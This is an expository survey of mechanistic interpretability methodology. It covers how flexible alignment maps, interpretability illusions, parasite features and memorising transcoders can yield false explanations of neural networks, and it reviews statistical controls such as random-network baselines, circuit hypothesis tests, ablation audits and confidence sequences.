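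The adder from the previous section illustrates the proof. Suppose the network adds a and b first, and the false hypothesis is that one layer holds a + c. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, a flexible enough map can recover the whole input from them. It can then store a + c in one coordinate and everything about the input in the others.

With (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the false algorithm sets a + c to 10 and adds b = 3, so it outputs 13. In the network, the swap produces a combination in which one coordinate holds the sum 10 and the others hold the input (1, 3, 5), whose a + c is 6. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can send it to any activations. It sends the combination to activations that make the network output 13, which exist by the third assumption. A map that sends every such combination to activations that produce the false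 algorithm's output passes every test. The full proof extends the construction from layer to layer.

A map like this is a lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues themselves describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. To test whether anyone would find such a map in practice, they trained some. Their flexible maps were neural networks that can run backwards as well as forwards.

Sutter and colleagues first returned to the network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike. When the map was limited to rotations, the scores for the algorithm "each pair is equal" had fallen in later layers. With a flexible map, they were nearly perfect in every layer, and even an untrained network reached over 80%. But the algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50%. The researchers think their map was too small for it, which shows that a map can exist without being easy to learn.

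One experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was a version of the one with John and Mary, such as completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

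A model can match an algorithm even when it can't give the algorithm's answers on its own. The perfect score must come from swaps that changed the activations, because the model gives wrong answers when its activations are unchanged. The map had learned to read information about the names from the activations and to write in values that made the model output the right name.

Simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before that point. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training, and a linear map came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy. So the complexity of the map needed seems to provide some information about the network even when the IIA is uninformative.

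Sutter and colleagues also tested a map on names absent from its training data, and the IIA was low. This check is useful because a map that has memorised how to produce particular names is not evidence that the model tracks who gave what to whom.

### Are networks' codes linear?

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow every map, they will find whatever they look for. The same difficulty arose with probes, because a powerful enough probe can itself learn to compute a property. Researchers proposed several ways of penalising complex probes but never agreed on one.

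The dilemma would be less serious if networks always used linear codes, but researchers disagree somewhat about whether they do. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) say in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that they know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly.

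Both statements can be true, partly because "linear" has more than one meaning. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle isn't a straight line, but it lies in a plane, and distributed alignment search can swap a plane by swapping two coordinates. Small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols are a harder case, because they store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. If the same symbol occurs at two positions, both copies lie on one line, so no rotation can give them separate coordinates.

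Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear codes for the Pythia models because the linear map's success closely followed the model's own performance, though they admit they can't formally justify this inference. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so it too may have supplied some of the answers.

### A direction that works only when patched

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't guarantee a true explanation either. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network with three hidden units that outputs whatever number x it receives. H1 and H3 copy x, H2 is always 0, and

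output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

H1 carries information about x but doesn't affect the output, and H2 could affect the output but never varies, so the network works through H3 alone.

To patch along a direction v, one measures how far the source and base activations extend along v and adds the difference to the base:

patched = base + (p(source) − p(base)) × v

Let the base be x = 1 and the source x = 5, and let v point halfway between H1 and H2. The patch then adds 2 to both H1 and H2.

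| | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| H1 patched | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H2 patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H3 patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Halfway direction patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Patching H1 or H2 separately does nothing, but patching the direction between them works as well as patching H3, so the IIA would be 100%. The patch takes information from a unit that has no effect on the output and uses it to activate a unit that is otherwise always off. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

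They expect such misleading results to be common inside the MLPs of transformers. An MLP's hidden layer has many directions that don't affect its output, and some of these will correlate with whatever the researcher is looking for. On the task with John and Mary, they used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one of GPT-2's MLPs that seemed to hold the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributes very little. They also found a direction for the same information whose role in the circuit held up under further checks, so the method can succeed. They think patches to the residual stream are less likely to mislead.

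They also show that patching a fact along one direction is nearly equivalent to a small weight edit like the ones ROME makes. Such an edit could work by opening a dormant route through an MLP that never stored the fact, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where causal tracing had not located them.

### The reply

Several developers of distributed alignment search rejected the word "illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the patch reveals a real fact about the network. When inputs vary, activations generally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can include such directions.

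They also point out that one can read the three-unit network as computing x − x + x. Since H2 is zero, H1 + H2 and H1 − H2 both equal x, and their difference is 2 × H2. On this reading, the network contains two further copies of x whose effects cancel, and patching the halfway direction changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues had considered a similar description but thought it implausible that so many MLPs would contain pairs that cancel perfectly.

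The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree on whether the cancelling copies are part of the mechanism. The problem with counting them is that almost any network would then have hidden copies of almost anything its activations contain, because the same rewriting works whenever one direction varies without affecting the output and another would affect the output but does not vary.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the test that Makelov and colleagues used to identify illusions. The test removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and checks whether patching along the remainder still works. For H3, which everyone accepts as genuine, the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so by this test H3 appears to be an illusion.

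This counterexample depends on not rescaling the shortened direction, but Makelov and colleagues' implementation rescales it to length 1. Wu and colleagues seem to be mistaken in saying that rescaling would make the result worse. The rescaled patch gives hidden activations of 1, 1.6 and 1.8 and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so H3 passes. The halfway direction also passes, so the test can't distinguish it from H3 in a network with a single output.

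The objection about GPT-2 is stronger. In the MLPs where Makelov and colleagues reported illusions, the IIA was between 0% and 4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the ordinary sentences right. The patches shifted the scores of the two names, but rarely by enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues would have treated such a low IIA as a failure to find anything. As of 2024, then, there was a convincing illusion in a toy network, but none that would have misled a careful user of IIA in a language model.

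### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that is harder to dismiss, and introduces the idea with an imaginary language model that correctly matches verbs to their subjects. The model is given an extra neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. This neuron is connected to nothing, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Elsewhere in the same layer, a direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and an alignment map can tie the new neuron to this direction. Swapping in the activation from "The woman next to the counter" then makes the model continue "The man next to the counter" with "are". The model seems to use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, although it does not.

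In a parasite feature, one direction distinguishes the inputs and another changes the output, and only the map connects them. The second direction can be one that the model uses all the time, unlike the dormant unit in the three-unit network, which never varied.

The paper proves that an invertible linear map can create such a connection if the two kinds of input are far enough apart. The map multiplies differences along the separating direction by a factor k and adds the result along the steering direction. The factor must be large enough that a swap between different kinds of input changes the output, but small enough that a swap between inputs of the same kind doesn't. Suppose the two kinds differ by at least 2, inputs of the same kind differ by at most 0.2, a push of 6 or more always reverses the output, and a push of less than 3 never does. Then k = 5 works, because swaps between kinds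 push by at least 5 × 2 = 10 and swaps within a kind push by at most 5 × 0.2 = 1. Rotations can't stretch distances, but a similar theorem holds for them under stricter conditions.

The experiments used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps rotated the whole layer and then applied a further linear transformation to just two coordinates. In the language model Pythia-1b, such a map made the verb's number depend on the subject's gender. The model's ordinary output is enough to refute the hypothesis that it normally chooses the verb's number this way.

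The other experiment tested an explanation of how language models add. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that language models also have a variable for this. If they do, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the model gets over 99% of such sums right, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded.

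To check the result, the researchers moved the activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from those without, and the perpendicular diagonal controlled whether the answer changed by ten. In the same check on genuine subject-verb agreement, the two directions were not perpendicular, and singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

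They then deleted the plane from the layer. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas deleting random planes left it at 99.12% (±0.13). The model evidently doesn't need this plane to add, although the slight drop means the plane may play a small role, and other components may have compensated for its loss. The map could also tie the carry to changes other than ten. If the test would equally have supported a model that carries by adding some other number, it is weak evidence that this model carries a 1.

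The weakest part of the paper is its definition of a parasitic feature, which requires the feature's two directions to be "causally independent" in the model. The paper gives informal signs of independence instead of a formal criterion. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated, but a carry and a change of ten are closely related, and a model could use one to produce the other in a later layer. The evidence that Llama doesn't do this here comes mainly from the perpendicular directions and the ablation, neither of which is part of an IIA score.

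### A replacement that memorises

The same problem can affect explanations that don't name an algorithm. Some researchers replace a layer with a transcoder and explain the model in terms of the transcoder's units. A transcoder is a second network that predicts the layer's output from its input while keeping most of its units inactive. Olah (2025) shows how a transcoder can match a layer's outputs but compute them differently, in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic.

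The layer in Olah's example computes the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

With random training data, a transcoder learns exactly these units. Olah then repeated one data point in the training data, p, which has a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder developed a unit that recognises and outputs p as a whole. The original layer has no such unit, but the transcoder learns one because its training penalises every active unit, and the penalty is smaller when one unit represents p than when three do.

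The two networks give the same outputs at p. Suppose the memorising unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and sends the result to the first three outputs. At p it gives 1, 1 and 1, like the original layer. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the original layer gives 0.9, 1 and 1, whereas this unit gives 0.9 for all three. In the transcoder, each of the three outputs depends on inputs that don't affect it in the original layer.

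Olah therefore tried training the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs, which almost completely removed the memorising unit. The fix is promising, but Olah points out that a transcoder might learn to manipulate its derivatives, and that an exact match may not be desirable in real models. A real model's neurons take part in several features, which adds many small derivatives that a clean explanation should leave out. A unit for a single data point can also be correct, because real models memorise some of their data.

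### Inputs that nobody tested

A transcoder that memorises will eventually fail on a new input, but some false explanations would pass every test on the available data. The network discussed earlier copies x₁ to its output and ignores x₂, and its two inputs are always equal. A false algorithm that copies x₂ instead gives the right output on both possible inputs and predicts the right result for every intervention on the steps between input and output. It also seems to satisfy the theory of causal abstraction developed by Geiger and colleagues, as long as the two inputs never differ.

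One defence is to restrict the explanation to cases where x₁ = x₂. Its predictions are then correct, but it still names the wrong input as the cause. For this network, it is easy to find the right one by entering 1 and 0 and looking at the output.

Passing a finite set of tests doesn't prove that an explanation holds for every input. For any such set, one can imagine a second network that behaves identically on all the tests but differently on one further input. An explanation that passes the tests fits both networks, so the tests alone can't establish what happens on that input. Any conclusion about it needs an additional assumption, such as that the network treats similar inputs similarly. That assumption is often reasonable, but it fails when an adversarial example fools the network.

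### Prediction, control and truth

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem but draw a milder conclusion from it. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who warned that on a loose definition of computation, almost any physical system would run almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard think even a contrived map provides perfect control, because it specifies how to change the network so that it behaves as the algorithm predicts. They are therefore willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every such statement is a good explanation.

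They also find it reassuring that the contrived maps were hard to find, and write that even reversible neural networks could not learn them. That is true only for the algorithm that stores the first object. The networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other algorithms, including the one on random language models.

On their account, a good explanation predicts what the system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike in that both match or neither does. If we explain this by saying that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows as well. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that explanations of language models can support such predictions too. Variables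 that researchers had located with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as a question about price ranges with the prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

The prediction standard works well against the maps that failed on new names, but less well against parasite features. A direction that separates sums with a carry from those without will probably do so for new sums too, so swaps along the map would keep working. The false explanation fails only when researchers try another kind of intervention, such as deleting the plane. Prediction is therefore a demanding standard only if it covers interventions unlike those the map was trained on.

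Geiger and colleagues also set three conditions for part of a network to represent something: the part must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. Because of the last condition, an IIA of 100% is not always the best goal. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as equal. An algorithm with the same error built in would match the network perfectly. The correct algorithm would match it less well, but it would let us explain the wrong answer by saying that the network misrepresents that pair.

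A pragmatist could be satisfied with an explanation that lets researchers predict and control the network's behavior. Wu and colleagues come close to this view when they judge an algorithm by how well it lets researchers control the network. The parasite feature is good enough for someone who only wants to change Llama's answer from 91 to 81, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how Llama adds.

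Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the realist view that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. They conclude that an explanation's faithfulness is well defined. They also require explanations to be falsifiable, so a realist has to look for further interventions just as a pragmatist does.

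The views still differ over one of Geiger and colleagues' own examples, a circuit that computes whether two pairs of objects are alike. The circuit compares the objects in the first pair but never uses the result, because it computes its final answer directly from all four objects. One can describe it as comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the two results, but then an intervention that sets the first comparison to "unequal" must also change how the circuit computes its final answer. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, the circuit can count as implementing this algorithm if such complicated interventions are allowed. On the realist view, the circuit doesn't work that way, even if the description accurately predicts the result of each intervention.

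## Sampling error and control comparisons

Running a network on one prompt with and without an intervention gives the exact effect on that prompt, but researchers usually want to make claims about prompts they haven't run. Suppose a circuit gives the right answer on 97 of 100 randomly chosen prompts. Its success rate on all such prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. Even if researchers knew that rate exactly, the circuit could still fail completely on some kinds of prompt.

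Picking out components after looking at the results creates another problem. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads had any average effect on a task and someone tested each at the 5% level, about seven would still seem to matter. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00035 here.

### Comparison with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested, so it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a BERT model whose weights are random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review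 was positive.

A Bonferroni correction would remove these correlations. It helps less with probes, which can predict sentiment from a random network better than chance. This is probably because even a random network gives each word its own vector, so the average vector still depends on whether a review contains words like "excellent".

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B networks with the same design and random weights, and then calculate

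p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but not significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than probes on random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word vectors.

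The same formula works for other scores. Flexible alignment maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on untrained language models, so a trained model with the same score would get a p-value of 1. The paper overstates its case in saying that no dead-salmon results can remain after full randomisation, because a random network will still pass a test at the 5% level up to one time in twenty. It acknowledges that better statistics can't distinguish between two explanations that fit equally well, and recommends reporting both.

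### Testing published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common claims about circuits into formal tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input. The circuit fails if the data show that it wins less than 40% or more than 60% of the time.
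- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains has no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit matters. The test adds random paths to the circuit and measures the effect of removing a connection from one of them. A circuit fails if any of its own connections does not clearly stand out from these, after a Bonferroni correction.

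The tests covered six circuits. The correct form of two is known because a program compiled them directly into a transformer's weights. Researchers found the other four in trained models. One of these four completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and another predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
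|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Python circuit's pass is doubtful because, according to an appendix to the paper, the circuit failed and fewer than half of its connections stood out.

The equivalence test counts how often a circuit beats the full model and ignores the margin, so a circuit that is very slightly worse on every input fails, while one that is slightly better on half of the inputs and much worse on the rest passes. The four circuits from trained models beat the full model on only 3% to 24% of inputs. The compiled circuits never beat it because their scores are identical to the model's, and Shi and colleagues count them as passing by design.

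A circuit passes the independence test if the test detects no relation, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues note that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference. The measured dependence for the induction circuit was 0.001, the same as for two of the circuits that failed, so its pass isn't strong evidence that nothing relevant remained outside it.

To see how much of a circuit was unnecessary, Shi and colleagues removed connections in order, starting with those that had the least effect. Removing about 20% of the connections in the John and Mary circuit had little effect on how closely it matched the model. For the later-year circuit the figure was about 50%, although the paper's introduction gives 20% for both. Both circuits were therefore larger than necessary by this measure, but the removed connections may still do something, because opposing contributions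 can cancel. In the John and Mary circuit, the match with the model rose and fell as connections were removed, which Shi and colleagues link to heads that work against the right answer.

The circuits are still much better than random selections. The circuits for the John and Mary task and the later-year task matched the model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Strangely, though, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the whole model when the replacement activations came from a similar prompt, but not when they were zero. In the John and Mary task, a likely reason is that replacing everything makes the model neutral between the two names, while replacing only the circuit leaves the opposing heads active, which shifts the output towards the wrong name.

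### An audit of attention-head ablation

A result can also be wrong because the code ablates the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error while auditing an existing program for GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer outputs 64 numbers. The layer concatenates these and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by a matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs. The program set 64 numbers to zero after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's output.

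On a task of repeating a four-word sequence, the effects from the faulty and corrected programs had a correlation of only 0.057 across the 144 heads. Their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. The faulty results would not have looked wrong, since they also ranked the heads with some large effects at the top.

Huang also shows that accuracy can miss an ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it got 99.5% right, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

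Huang used 100 examples to select the five heads with the largest effects and another 100 to measure them again, to avoid choosing and testing heads on the same data. On the new examples, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind had an average effect as large as that of the selected heads.

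This comparison rules out luck in the choice of examples, but it is fairly easy to pass. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves of the data, so the top five were nearly certain to beat random heads. Whether they matter specifically for copying is harder to establish. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27, and the difference of 0.139 between the tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078). With 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). Huang therefore doesn't claim that the heads are specific to copying. Addition is a weak control, though, because GPT-2 can't do it and so has no working computation to disrupt. A task that the model does well would be a better control.

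### Pushes of the same size

Even a correct ablation both removes what a component computed and pushes the residual stream away from its usual value. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* separates these two effects in an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. If replacing a block's output with its average changes three numbers by 3, 0 and −1, the control might change them by 0, −1 and 3. The control's change has the same size and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

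On 50,000 images, removing one block from the smallest model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled pushes lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. The 90% interval for the average difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points. Before the main runs, the researchers had decided to treat differences within 0.10 points as equivalent. The whole interval falls within that margin, which is stronger evidence of similarity than failing to find a difference.

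A push of a given size did several times more damage at the attention blocks than at the Mamba blocks. The attention blocks always come last within a stage, so the difference could be due to their position rather than their type. Without the control, it might have been taken as evidence that attention contributes more than Mamba. The control can detect when content matters. In DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more damage than shuffled ones.

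The average difference is small partly because removing any single block does little damage in this model. Relative to that damage, what the blocks compute mattered about as much for accuracy as it did in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier. Removing all the blocks of one type at once also did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, far more than shuffled pushes did. The blocks therefore carry important information together, and removing them one at a time would miss most of it.

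### Checking the result while the experiment runs

Researchers often look at a score after a few hundred runs and decide whether to continue. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because every look is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses confidence sequences instead. With 95% probability, all the intervals in the sequence contain the true average score, so the interval is still valid whenever the researcher stops.

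One way to construct such a sequence is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. After n runs, the permitted error and the margin on either side of the observed average are

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

margin = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

The δₙ add up to exactly 0.05 however long the experiment continues. The formula applies only if scores lie between 0 and 1 and the runs are drawn at random from the inputs and interventions that the claim covers.

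The paper applies this to a 13-head circuit for the John and Mary task. The score is the normalised logit difference from activation patching, cut off at 0 and 1. The average score was 0.972, and after 1,875 runs the margin had fallen to 0.072, which was enough to certify that the true average is at least 0.90.

A second construction needed only 102 runs. Imagine betting one dollar against the claim that the true average is 0.90. After each run, the money is multiplied by

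1 + λ × (score − 0.90)

where λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the run. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to 20 dollars is at most one in twenty. We can therefore reject the claim as soon as that happens. If every score were 0.972 and λ had its maximum value of 0.5, the money would grow by 3.6% per run and reach 20 dollars after 85 runs. The real experiment took slightly longer because the bets start at zero and increase as evidence accumulates. This method is faster because it takes advantage of scores that vary little, whereas the first allows for the worst possible variation.

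The method also works when researchers deliberately look for failures. If they draw a suspicious intervention four times as often as planned, they give each of its results a quarter of the weight, so the average still describes the original set of interventions. When a researcher scans many circuits and reports the best one, the paper recommends dividing the 5% among all the circuits scanned, as in the Bonferroni correction.

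A circuit with just three heads also passed the 0.90 threshold, after 110 runs, so a certified score is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. The choice of interventions can matter far more than sampling error. In a digit classifier, a simplified network that kept 256 of a layer's 512 units agreed with the original 99% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

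### Testing the metrics themselves

None of these procedures shows whether a score measures the right thing. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested over thirty metrics on ten simulated systems that have an agreed correct description. It also tested whether the metrics detected the error when each description was deliberately made incorrect, by altering either the system or the description.

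Only metrics based on interventions reliably separated the correct descriptions from the broken ones, and only if they also intervened on parts of the system that the description leaves out. Suppose a network adds a, b and c, and a description mentions only a and b. If c is 0 in every test, the description always predicts the right sum, but setting c to 5 makes its prediction wrong.

Méloux and colleagues propose a metric called the Causal Abstraction Error. To compute it, they draw an intervention on the simple model, pick at random one of the detailed states that correspond to it, carry out both interventions and measure how far the results differ. They also intervene on the parts that the explanation omits. The metric passed every test on all ten systems, and its value sometimes stabilized after only 30 interventions.

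The researchers wrote the translation between each system and its description by hand, so these tests don't show how well the metric would work when a flexible search finds the translation, as with parasite features. They also designed the metric after seeing which other metrics had failed on the same systems. A fairer test would use new systems, as Huang measured the selected heads on new examples.
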